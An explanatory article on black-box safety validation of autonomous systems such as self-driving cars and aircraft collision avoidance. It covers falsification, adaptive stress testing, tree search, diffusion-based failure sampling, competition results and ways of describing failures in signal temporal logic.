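# Black-box safety validation of autonomous systems: what it needs before it can be relied on in safety-critical use

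## What is black-box safety validation, and what would it mean to rely on it?

Black-box safety validation tests autonomous systems, such as the software that drives a car or keeps aircraft apart, by searching for situations in which they fail. Engineers run the system in a simulator while a search program changes the simulated conditions, for example by adding noise to a sensor or making another driver brake, to find a sequence of changes that ends in an accident. The program uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it can test a system whose inner workings are secret or too complicated to analyse.

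Testing in the real world can be too dangerous while a system is still in development, and a mature system may fail so rarely that ordinary test drives or flights never show how. Researchers have approached the problem with methods from optimisation, robot path planning, machine learning and statistics. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) described this work in a common notation in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A cyber-physical system is one in which software and physical machinery interact over time. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used the same framing in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* to test a ship's collision avoidance system against other vessels steered by a search algorithm.

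### The set-up

The *system under test* is whatever the engineers want to examine. It acts in a simulated environment, and the search program, which Corso and colleagues call the adversary, applies *disturbances* to that environment. A disturbance can be sensor noise, a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace. The search program picks one at every time step, producing a *disturbance trajectory* $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ for the whole run. The simulator turns this into a sequence of states $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, which records, for instance, each vehicle's position and speed. Because the system and the environment stay fixed, only the disturbances can change how a run ends.

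The search also needs a *safety property*, written $\psi$, which specifies precisely what must never happen. A run that violates it is a failure, written $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$. A *disturbance model*, $p(\mathbf{x})$, gives the probability of each disturbance trajectory in the real environment. Engineers build it from expert judgement or recorded data. Falsification, the simplest kind of search, can be done without this model, but engineers need it to estimate how likely a failure is.

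*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies the same arrangement to a commercial driving stack, the chain of software that turns sensor readings into steering and braking. The researchers add noise to the stack's observations at each time step and watch the control commands it outputs. They don't need to modify the planning software.

### A left turn across an oncoming car

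*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) has a small example that shows how the parts fit together, and later sections return to it. The car under test is about to turn left at a junction while another car comes towards it. Time advances in steps of 0.18 seconds, and at each step the search chooses one of seven options for the oncoming car.

| Disturbance to the oncoming car | Size | Probability per step |
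|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.976 |
| Medium braking | −1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Medium acceleration | +1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major braking | −3.0 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Major acceleration | +3.0 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Toggled turn signal | – | 0.001 |
| Changed turn intention | – | 0.001 |

The braking and acceleration are added to whatever the oncoming car would have done anyway. The car under test follows simple rules. It keeps its distance from traffic ahead and predicts what oncoming cars will do from their turn signals and right of way. In one version, it starts 15 metres from the centre of the junction at 9 m/s, with the other car 29 metres away at 10 m/s. Without disturbances, it completes the turn before the other car arrives. If the other car starts at 20 m/s instead, the car under test waits. A failure here means a collision.

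Corso and Kochenderfer treat the steps as independent, so the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Take five steps, a little under a second, in which the oncoming car accelerates hard at one given step and does nothing unusual in the other four:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = 0.976^4 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0009$$

The probability of five steps with no disturbance is about 0.89, but it falls to roughly one in a million if major accelerations occur at two given steps.

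Treating the time steps as independent simplifies the arithmetic, but it is a strong assumption. A driver who starts to accelerate hard usually continues for more than a fifth of a second, and a model with independent steps greatly underestimates how often that happens. For a second scenario, with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, Corso and Kochenderfer used a model in which acceleration can change only gradually.

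Even this toy problem has $7^5 = 16{,}807$ trajectories of five steps. One collision that Corso and Kochenderfer found happens after eleven steps (1.98 seconds), and there are nearly two billion trajectories of that length.

### Writing the safety property down

A requirement such as "the cars must not collide" is clear in ordinary language, but requirements that involve several quantities over a period of time can be ambiguous. Researchers often write these in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. STL combines comparisons such as "distance less than 500" with *and*, *or* and *not*, and adds time operators such as *always* ($\Box$) and *eventually* ($\Diamond$).

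Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. With $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the two separations, the rule is

$$\psi = \Box_{[0,\infty)}\, \neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\wedge\, d_v < 100)$$

or, in words: at all times from the start, it is not the case that both separations are below their limits. Either one alone may be small. Aircraft pass directly above one another quite safely if the vertical gap is large enough.

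A formula like this gives a yes or no for each run. It also gives a number, the *robustness*, which measures how far the run was from breaking the rule. At any moment the aircraft are safe if at least one separation exceeds its limit, so the larger of the two margins is the one that counts. Over the whole run, the worst moment counts:

$$\rho(\mathbf{s}, \psi) = \min_t \; \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

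Suppose that at the worst moment the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically. The margins are −50 and +30, so the robustness is 30 and the rule holds with 30 feet to spare. If the vertical gap had been 80 feet, the margins would have been −50 and −20 and the robustness −20, which is a failure. A search can use robustness to tell a near miss from an uneventful run before it has found any failure.

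Two aircraft at the same height and 600 feet apart have a robustness of 100, and so do two aircraft with one 200 feet directly above the other, although the first pair has a fifth more than the required gap and the second has twice the required gap. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the robustness in this way. Rescaling the quantities helps, but engineers then need to know each one's range in advance.

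### Three tasks

The least demanding thing to ask of a search is *falsification*, which means finding any disturbance trajectory that makes the system fail:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

*Most-likely failure analysis* asks for the failure with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

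*Failure probability estimation* asks how likely it is that a run drawn from the disturbance model fails in any way at all. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the run is a failure and 0 when it is not:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

The left-turn example shows how different the answers can be. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars collide within five steps if and only if the oncoming car accelerates hard at the first step. What it does in the other four steps doesn't matter, so $7^4 = 2{,}401$ trajectories end in a collision. Falsification succeeds if it returns any of them, including one with five rare events in a row and a probability of $10^{-15}$. Most-likely failure analysis returns the one in which four uneventful steps follow the acceleration, with a probability of 0.0009. The failure probability is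 the sum over all 2,401, which is exactly 0.001.

Corso told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the tasks build on one another and together increase confidence in a system. Of nine tools available when the survey appeared, seven offered only falsification, the easiest task. One of the other two could look for the most likely failure, and the other could estimate the probability of failure.

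### Why not prove that the system is safe?

None of the three tasks proves that a system is safe. Engineers distinguish *verification*, proving that a system meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, checking that it does its intended job in the environment where it will operate. Sitorus and colleagues state the difference between proof and testing formally. In the notation used here, verification shows that $f(\mathbf{x}) \in \psi$ for every possible $\mathbf{x}$, while testing shows it only for the finite set of trajectories that were run. A single counterexample is therefore enough to show that a system is unsafe, but successful runs can't prove it safe unless they cover every possible trajectory.

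Proof normally needs a *white-box* method, which works from the system's equations, code or network weights. Grey-box methods use partial knowledge of the system. Sometimes developers can't see inside the system. Sitorus and colleagues describe ship simulations assembled from different suppliers' components, each delivered as compiled code that hides the algorithms and protects the supplier's intellectual property. But even being able to read every line of code may not make proof any easier if the system contains a large neural network.

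The yearly competition for neural network verification tools gives a fair picture of what can now be proved about such networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls verifying them an open problem. A long-standing benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which was also the largest in the previous year's contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). For that network, the tools only have to determine whether changes to the pixels of a given picture can alter its label.

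The competition includes networks closer to those in a modern car, but only in reduced form. The organisers' benchmark for YOLO, a well-known object detector, replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one and feeds it images of 52 by 52 pixels. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even on networks that researchers had trained to make proofs easier, the competition's winning tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. These limits may well change, since two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the programming agent Claude Code.

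Size is only part of the difficulty. The proofs about ACAS Xu concern what a network outputs for a given range of inputs, but the 500-foot rule concerns a whole encounter, in which each advisory changes where the aircraft will be when the network gives the next one. Some entries in the competition do include the physics of the controlled machine, but one such benchmark uses between two and six numbers to describe its machines, many fewer than a busy junction needs.

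Black-box methods trade formal guarantees for scalability, according to a Stanford AI Lab overview of the field, which lets them test a complete system. Developers can also combine them with formal verification, for example by proving a property of one small component and searching for failures of the whole system. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches both approaches within one framework.

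### Finding faults and deciding on release

When a search finds a failure in a system that is still in development, the engineer replays the run, works out what went wrong, changes the design and searches again. The method doesn't need to be very reliable for this use. A search that misses most of the faults is still worth running if it finds one that nobody knew about, and a failure that turns out to depend on an implausible coincidence wastes only a few hours of the engineer's time.

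Anyone deciding whether to deploy the system, or a regulator reviewing that decision, has to consider the failures that the search did not find. Corso and colleagues write that a system counts as safe if adequate exploration finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Both conditions are claims about the whole space of disturbances, but the search covers only a tiny part of it. The Stanford AI Lab's overview says that how sure anyone can be after a search finds no failures is an unsolved question.

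Evidence for release therefore has to meet requirements that matter much less in debugging. One is that people must be able to understand the failures. In the crosswalk scenario, a disturbance consists of six numbers at each step, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for sensor noise, so a collision after three seconds is a list of ninety numbers. Engineers can't easily tell from such lists whether two collisions have the same cause, or whether a repair removed a whole failure mode or only the instance they looked at. Corso (2021), in the thesis *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, identifies this as a weakness of sampling methods, which produce examples of failure without a general description.

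The search must also work for the system and traffic that the decision is about. If a second oncoming car has the same seven options, each step has 49 combinations, and there are about four billion billion trajectories of eleven steps. Results for one simplified car at one junction cannot justify a decision about a vehicle that will meet several cars, cyclists and pedestrians at once. Developers also keep changing the system, so the search must be repeated for each new version.

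Finally, the test conditions must match those in which the system will work. If the simulated brakes grip better than the real ones, the simulator will miss some real collisions. If the tests cover only dry roads, they don't show how the system behaves in rain. An error in the disturbance model is harder to notice, because it carries directly into the result. In the illustration above, the failure probability of 0.001 is the probability the model assigns to a major acceleration at the first step. If real drivers do that ten times as often, the true failure probability is 0.01, but running more simulations with the same model will only bring the estimate closer to 0.001.

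## How does a search find failures that random testing misses?

Monte Carlo testing runs many simulations with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model. Suppose the cars in the left-turn example collide within five steps only if the oncoming car accelerates hard at both the second and fourth steps. If this has a probability of one in a million under the model, random testing takes about a million runs, on average, to produce one collision.

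A search program that measures how closely the cars pass can find a collision much sooner. It first simulates the run without disturbances and then tries every way of changing a single step, which takes 30 runs (six alternatives at each of five steps). If a hard acceleration at the second step brings the cars closer together than any other change, the program keeps it and tries the 24 possible changes to the remaining steps. One of those, a hard acceleration at the fourth step, makes the cars collide.

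The program saves runs by choosing disturbances directly, so it can try a rare one as easily as a common one, and by using near misses to decide what to try next. Near misses help only if they guide the search toward a failure. If the cars came no closer until both accelerations had happened, the program would have to search among the 360 possible pairs of changes.

Random testing needs a very large number of runs to find rare failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) simulated a lunar lander with noisy sensors that missed its pad about once in 1.8 million random landings. They ran two billion landings to collect 1,000 misses.

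### Optimisation guided by a safety score

An optimiser searches over whole disturbance trajectories, each written as one long list of numbers, for the one that minimises an objective function. The objective is usually the robustness or the *miss distance*, the smallest gap between two vehicles or aircraft during the run.

Simulated annealing is a simple example. The program takes a trajectory $\mathbf{x}$, changes it slightly at random to get $\mathbf{x}'$, and simulates the result. If $\mathbf{x}'$ is a failure, the search is over. If it merely has a lower cost than $\mathbf{x}$, the program continues from $\mathbf{x}'$. If it has a higher cost, the program may still continue from it, with probability

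$$\exp\big(-\beta\,[c(\mathbf{x}') - c(\mathbf{x})]\big)$$

For the two aircraft that must stay 500 feet apart, if $\beta$ is 0.1 per foot, the program accepts a trajectory with 10 feet more robustness than the current one 37% of the time. If the trajectory has 50 feet more robustness, the program accepts it less than 1% of the time. Accepting a few safer trajectories lets the search leave dead ends, where the current run is not a failure but every small change makes it safer.

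Other optimisers choose the next trajectory differently. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of trajectories and combine the least safe ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the costs measured so far and uses it to pick the next trajectory, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with long trajectories and large numbers of samples. Engineers can direct any of these methods towards likely failures by subtracting a multiple of the trajectory's probability from its cost.

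Optimisation only requires the simulator to accept a disturbance trajectory and return one number, so the simulator's internal state can stay hidden. But the program has to search over whole trajectories, and, as Corso and colleagues point out in their survey, the number of these grows exponentially with the length of the run.

A search guided by the cost can also miss failures. In the left-turn example, the car under test turns ahead of an oncoming car at 10 m/s but waits for one at 20 m/s. A search that narrows the gap by speeding up the oncoming car will eventually make the car under test wait, and the gap will suddenly widen. Collisions may occur only in a narrow range of speeds just below that point, or they may require something else, such as a misleading turn signal.

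### Growing a tree of reachable states

Path planning methods come from robotics and make use of the state of the simulated world. The best known, the *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT), starts from the initial state and adds one state at a time:

1. Pick a random target state, for example the car under test in the middle of the junction with the oncoming car 5 metres away.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
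3. Look for a disturbance that moves the simulation from that state towards the target. With a black box, this means trying several disturbances or running a small optimisation.
4. Simulate one step with the chosen disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree.

When the tree reaches a failure state, the branch leading to it gives the disturbance trajectory. Random targets keep the tree growing into new regions, and trajectories that begin the same way share a branch. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab overview, RRT found a failure of an adaptive cruise control system in which the car ahead moved in a complicated pattern that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

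For this to work, the simulator must expose its state. It must also be able to start from any state in the tree, or at least replay the steps that led there with exactly the same result. If the simulator contains randomness that the search doesn't control, a replay may reach a different state.

Even with a suitable simulator, "nearest" can be hard to define. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that there is no obvious way to measure distance between states with many variables of different types and scales. In the left-turn example, ordinary distance treats a 3-metre error in a car's position as equal to a 3 m/s error in its speed. It also ignores whether the car can physically get from one state to the other.

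If the disturbances can move the system into only a small part of the state space, most random targets lie outside it. The same few states at the edge are repeatedly the nearest to these targets, and the tree stops growing. Some versions penalise a state each time it fails to produce a new one, or replace distance with an estimate of travel time. Another variant works backwards from a collision. It did better at finding rare failures of a cruise control system, according to Corso and colleagues, but it needs more computation and a simulator that can start from any observed state. Long runs remain a problem for all versions because the trees become very large.

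### Reinforcement learning and the most likely failure

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. Here the actions are disturbances, and the program chooses them one step at a time.

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues explain that likelihood matters because a search can almost always reach some failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, for example, and no driver could avoid it. AST makes such failures unattractive through its reward, which depends at each step on the current state $s_t$ and the disturbance $x_t$:

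| Situation at step $t$ | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has reached a failure | $0$ |
| Time has run out without a failure | $-\lambda$ |
| The run is still going | $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ |

The logarithm is close to zero for a common disturbance and strongly negative for a rare one. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

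Compare two five-step failures in the left-turn example, using the probabilities that Corso and Kochenderfer assigned. One contains a single major acceleration and four steps without a disturbance:

$$4\log 0.976 + \log 0.001 \approx -0.10 - 6.91 \approx -7.0$$

The other contains three major accelerations and two steps without a disturbance:

$$2\log 0.976 + 3\log 0.001 \approx -0.05 - 20.72 \approx -20.8$$

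AST ranks the failure with one acceleration higher. It is nearly a million times as likely as the other.

The penalty $\lambda$ has to be large. Five quiet steps lower the score by only 0.12, so with $\lambda = 5$ a safe run would score about −5.1, higher than either collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. The per-metre term gives near misses a smaller penalty, which the basic reward doesn't do.

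Engineers can combine this reward with several learning algorithms. *Monte Carlo tree search* keeps a tree of the disturbances it has tried. In each round, the program follows the tree downwards, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has seldom visited. At the end of a branch, it adds a new disturbance, then uses a simple fixed rule to choose the disturbances for the rest of the run. It uses the run's score to update its estimate for every branch it followed. If runs that begin with a hard acceleration score well, later rounds will more often begin that way.

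When disturbances can take any value in a continuous range, nearly every draw is new, so the program would rarely return to an old branch. Lee and colleagues therefore add branches to the tree only slowly as the number of visits grows.

Lee and colleagues' version of the tree search can work with a simulator that reveals almost nothing. It controls only the random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate random events. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so a list of seeds defines a disturbance trajectory. They used this method to test aircraft collision avoidance software without access to the simulator's state. But the search cannot choose a particular disturbance. In the left-turn example, a major acceleration would come up about once in every thousand new seeds, although the search can return to it once it has appeared.

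Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose each disturbance from the current state. It can handle long runs, continuous disturbances and simulators that are themselves random. The network normally has to observe the state after every step, but Koren and Kochenderfer developed a version that needs only the initial state and the earlier disturbances. These methods may need very large numbers of simulations, and their training can be fragile.

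### Many copies of one failure

A search can keep finding failures without showing engineers anything new. Once it has found one failure, small variations on it usually fail too and score almost as well. To reach a different kind of failure, the search may have to try many safe runs, each with a heavy penalty, so it concentrates on variations of the first failure. Researchers call this *mode collapse*.

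Corso, Du and colleagues demonstrated this with two cars approaching a crosswalk and one pedestrian on each side. They used AST to find 25 failures. In all 25, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car, which a car can do little to prevent.

They then changed the reward so that a failure earned a bonus for being unlike those already found. To compare two runs, the program cuts each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres. The bonus is proportional to the failure's average distance from the best failures so far. With the same number of iterations, the search again returned 25 failures, but now the pedestrian caused 15 of them. In four of the other ten, the first car braked too little for the pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too closely.

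The new failures are much more useful to an engineer, but the test covered only one scenario, and more than half of the results were still of the old type. The distance between two failures on a map is also a rough guide to whether their causes differ. A car may follow almost the same path whether it brakes late because of sensor noise or because its rules are wrong. Finally, a large enough bonus can outweigh likelihood. In the left-turn example, a bonus above 13.8 would make the failure with three major accelerations score higher than the one with a single acceleration.

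In a separate change to the reward, Corso, Du and colleagues dealt with unavoidable collisions by counting a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* for more than a chosen share of the run. These formal driving rules define safe distances and the proper response when a situation becomes dangerous. With the ordinary reward, most of the collisions were not the car's fault, including one in which a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise caused it to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. The researchers did not combine the two changes in one reward.

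Tree searches can use coverage for the same purpose. Some versions of RRT divide the state space into regions and choose more targets in the regions where the tree has few states. Another version adds a state only if it differs enough from those already in the tree. Both methods keep the search from concentrating in one region, but a tree can spread evenly through the state space and still contain only one kind of failure, because most of the states it covers are safe.

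### Generating failures with a diffusion model

*Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS), the method of Delecki and colleagues, aims to produce failures in the proportions in which they would really occur. Formally, it tries to sample from the disturbance model restricted to failures:

$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{failure}) \propto \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\; p(\mathbf{x})$$

Suppose again that the cars collide if and only if the oncoming car accelerates hard at the first of five steps. The most likely of the 2,401 failures, with four quiet steps after the acceleration, should make up about 91% of the samples, and the other 2,400 should make up the remaining 9%. AST would search only for the most likely failure.

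A diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. In DiFS the data are disturbance trajectories, and the model also receives a number stating how much robustness the resulting run should have. At first it has seen few failures or none, so the training lowers the target gradually:

1. Draw 10,000 trajectories from the disturbance model, simulate them and record the robustness of each. Train the diffusion model on the results.
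2. Set a threshold so that the least safe half of the runs lie at or below it.
3. Generate 10,000 new trajectories, with requested robustness values spread between the threshold and the failure level, and simulate them to find their true robustness.
4. Add these runs to the collection and retrain the model on every run at or below the threshold. Then set a new threshold from the least safe half of the latest batch.
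5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level, which means that at least half of the latest batch are failures.

Delecki and colleagues kept the least safe 30% instead of half for an F-16 autopilot, their hardest problem. On a small test problem, training took about four rounds when the model received the requested robustness and eight when it did not.

Like an optimiser, DiFS needs only a simulator that takes a trajectory and returns its robustness. Delecki and colleagues compared it with AST and the *cross-entropy method*. Like DiFS, the cross-entropy method moves towards failure in stages, but it fits a much simpler distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves. On each problem, all three methods used the same number of simulations, either 50,000 or 100,000.

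The experiments covered five problems. In the toy problem, a failure occurs only when two random numbers are both extreme. In the second, random forces push a pendulum, which can fall to the left or the right. In the third, a car crosses a junction with noisy information about another vehicle. The last two were the lunar lander and the autopilot, which must pull an F-16 out of a dive from 600 feet. Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures of each system by random testing. They then measured *coverage*, the share of these failures that had at least one generated sample close by, so a method that finds only one kind of failure scores low.

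| Problem | Numbers in a trajectory | Failure probability | Coverage, DiFS | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Junction | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.88 | No failures found | 0.03 |
| F-16 autopilot | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.002 |

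DiFS had the best coverage on every problem by a wide margin, but it didn't always produce the most failures. For the lander, 91% of AST's trajectories failed after training, compared with 67% for DiFS. At the junction, AST and the cross-entropy method both had higher failure rates than DiFS. An engineer who needs only one example of a failure may be better off with AST, which wasn't designed to reproduce the whole range of failures. On the F-16, DiFS took 7.6 hours, AST 12.9 hours and the cross-entropy method about 40 minutes.

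These coverage figures could be measured only because the simulators were fast enough for huge numbers of random runs. A full driving simulator that takes a minute per run would be too slow to collect 1,000 genuine failures this way, so engineers would not know what share of the failures DiFS had missed. Running DiFS for 100,000 simulations would also take about ten weeks at that speed, unless many ran in parallel.

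Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the choice of scenario in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*. They argue that methods which first pick an environment and then look for a failure within it have to find two rare events in a row. If one environment in a thousand is dangerous, and one run in a thousand fails there, only one run in a million is a failure. DiffTilt samples environments and runs together and shifts probability towards the combinations closest to failure. Khandait and colleagues prove that this makes failures more frequent and works better than sampling in two stages.

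### Choosing an algorithm

Developers of falsification tools compare them each year in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools on simulated systems such as an automatic gearbox, a line of five cars and a pacemaker. Each tool made ten attempts to violate each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers then independently checked most of the reported violations. They could not confirm some of those reported by a tool that checks signals only at separate moments, not continuously.

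The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded for four requirements, in the part of the competition where all tools had to use the same form of input.

| Requirement | Random testing | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Gearbox: speed stays below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays low | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
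| Five cars: gap between the last two follows a timed rule | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Pacemaker: number of paced beats stays within limits | 6 | 7 | Not run | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Random testing found no violation of the first requirement in 15,000 simulations. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, found one in the first simulation of every attempt. Full throttle with no braking is an obvious input to try, and the benchmark may also have been in GPT-5's training data, since it was published about a decade ago. On the five-car requirement, GLLMPro failed to find a violation in three attempts, while random testing found one in all ten of its attempts, after an average of 37 simulations.

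A search can do worse than random testing, as the second gearbox requirement shows. ARIsTEO saves time by searching a fast approximation of the system and then checking the result on the original, but only four of its attempts on this requirement found a violation. ForeSee uses tree search to pick out parts of a safety formula, so that quantities with large values don't dominate the rest. It did well on the gearbox but never found a violation on the pacemaker.

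CRLFal had the most consistent results. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward that reflects how much each part of a run contributes to a violation. With a limit of only 100 simulations, it found a violation in all ten attempts for 15 of the 16 requirements it was tested on. For the other requirement, it succeeded in eight of the ten attempts, while random testing never succeeded. Its developers reported results only for the gearbox and the five cars, so its performance on the other systems is unknown.

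The organisers declared no winner, and the comparison is uneven. The teams used their own computers, and some tuned their tools for each requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo's results date from 2025, and the Bayesian optimiser in the table had only 1,500 simulations for all of a system's requirements combined. With another algorithm, Part-X, Ψ-TaLiRo found a violation of the first gearbox requirement in all ten attempts, after about 30 simulations on average.

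An engineer can't use RRT if the simulator returns only a score at the end of a run. The competition results give no good reason to rely on just one of the remaining methods. They strongly support including random testing, which needs no tuning and found violations that more elaborate tools missed. No tool found a violation of the pressure requirement for a steam condenser, and the results don't show whether one exists.

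## Can people understand the failures that a search finds?

A search returns a failure as a disturbance trajectory, which is a list of numbers with no indication of which ones caused the failure. In the crosswalk scenario, perhaps three or four of the ninety numbers caused the collision, and the rest are values that the search happened to draw. An engineer can replay the run, but one replay doesn't show which details could have been different without preventing the collision.

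"Understanding" a failure can mean being able to read a description of it, reproduce it, explain its cause, or repair it. For example, anyone can read the description "the oncoming car switches on its turn signal but drives straight on", and the description reproduces the failure if new runs that fit it also end in collisions. But it leaves out the cause, which is a rule in the car under test that treats a turn signal as proof that the other car will turn. Even a correct account of the cause helps little unless it leads to a repair that removes the failure mode without creating new failures.

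*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers need transparency to debug a system, while regulators need it to audit and certify one. There is little research on what to do with a failure after finding it. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) searched ten years of literature and found only 15 papers. It divides the work into tasks close to the standards above: simplifying the scenario, locating the fault, explaining the failure and repairing the system.

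### Searching for a description

Corso and Kochenderfer search for the description itself. Their program looks for an STL formula $\varphi$ about the disturbances such that any trajectory satisfying it makes the system fail. It also prefers formulas whose failures are likely. Each formula gets the score

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{x} \in \varphi)}\big[\,p(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\,\big]$$

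To estimate it, the program draws trajectories that satisfy $\varphi$, gives each one its own probability if it ends in a failure and zero if it doesn't, and takes the average. The whole method runs as follows:

1. Write 1,000 formulas at random. A grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid formulas, starts from an empty slot and fills it in stages. The slot might become "always, from time ... to time ..., ...", and the three new slots might become 0, 0.36 seconds and "the oncoming car accelerates hard". Formulas can be at most ten levels deep.
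2. Turn each formula into constraints on single time steps. "Always" fixes every step in its interval. "Eventually" needs only one step, so the program picks one at random and leaves the others free. For "A or B" it picks one of the two.
3. Draw trajectories that meet the constraints, taking everything the constraints leave free from the disturbance model. The program therefore never has to wait for a rare event to come up by chance.
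4. Simulate the trajectories and compute the formula's score.
5. Breed a new population by genetic programming, which treats each formula as a tree of smaller parts. The program copies a good formula with probability 0.3, puts a part of one formula into another with probability 0.3, and replaces a part with a new random one with probability 0.4.
6. After 30 generations, return the formula with the best score.

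To see what the score favours, suppose again that the cars in the left-turn example collide within five steps if and only if the oncoming car accelerates hard at the first step.

| What the formula requires | Runs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard acceleration at the first step | 100% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hard acceleration at the first two steps | 100% | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No disturbance at the last four steps | 0.1% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
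| Hard acceleration at the first step and no disturbance at the last four | 100% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Requiring a second hard acceleration, which isn't needed for the collision, makes the score about a thousand times lower. Leaving out the acceleration that is needed lowers it by about as much. An engineer would want both of these penalties. But the longest formula in the table scores slightly higher than the correct one, even though it also constrains the last four steps, which have no effect on the outcome. Fixing those steps at their most probable value makes every trajectory more probable, and the score has no penalty for length.

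### What the formulas show

Corso and Kochenderfer tried three starting positions for the left turn and two versions of the crosswalk, one with small sensor errors and one with large ones. For each, they drew 500 runs from the best formula.

| Scenario | Best formula, in words | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, other car 29 m away at 10 m/s | Major acceleration in the first two steps | 96.8% |
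| Left turn, other car 29 m away at 20 m/s | Turn signal toggled at the first step | 99.4% |
| Left turn, other car 43 m away at 29 m/s | Turn signal toggled or major braking in the first two steps | 16.4% |
| Crosswalk, small sensor errors | Pedestrian's acceleration always 0.019 m/s² along the road and −0.026 m/s² across it | 100% |
| Crosswalk, large sensor errors | Pedestrian's acceleration always −0.32 and −0.27 m/s², and an error of 0.26 m/s in the measured speed across the road | 100% |

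The baseline for comparison drew runs from a distribution that makes unusual disturbances more common. In the left turn, all seven options were equally likely, and 0.8% of runs failed from the first starting position and 0.18% from the third. In the crosswalk, the baseline doubled the typical size of the disturbances, and 13% and 8% of runs failed. The comparison favors the formulas, because each came from a search over 30 generations of 1,000 formulas, with simulations for each one, while the baseline used no search.

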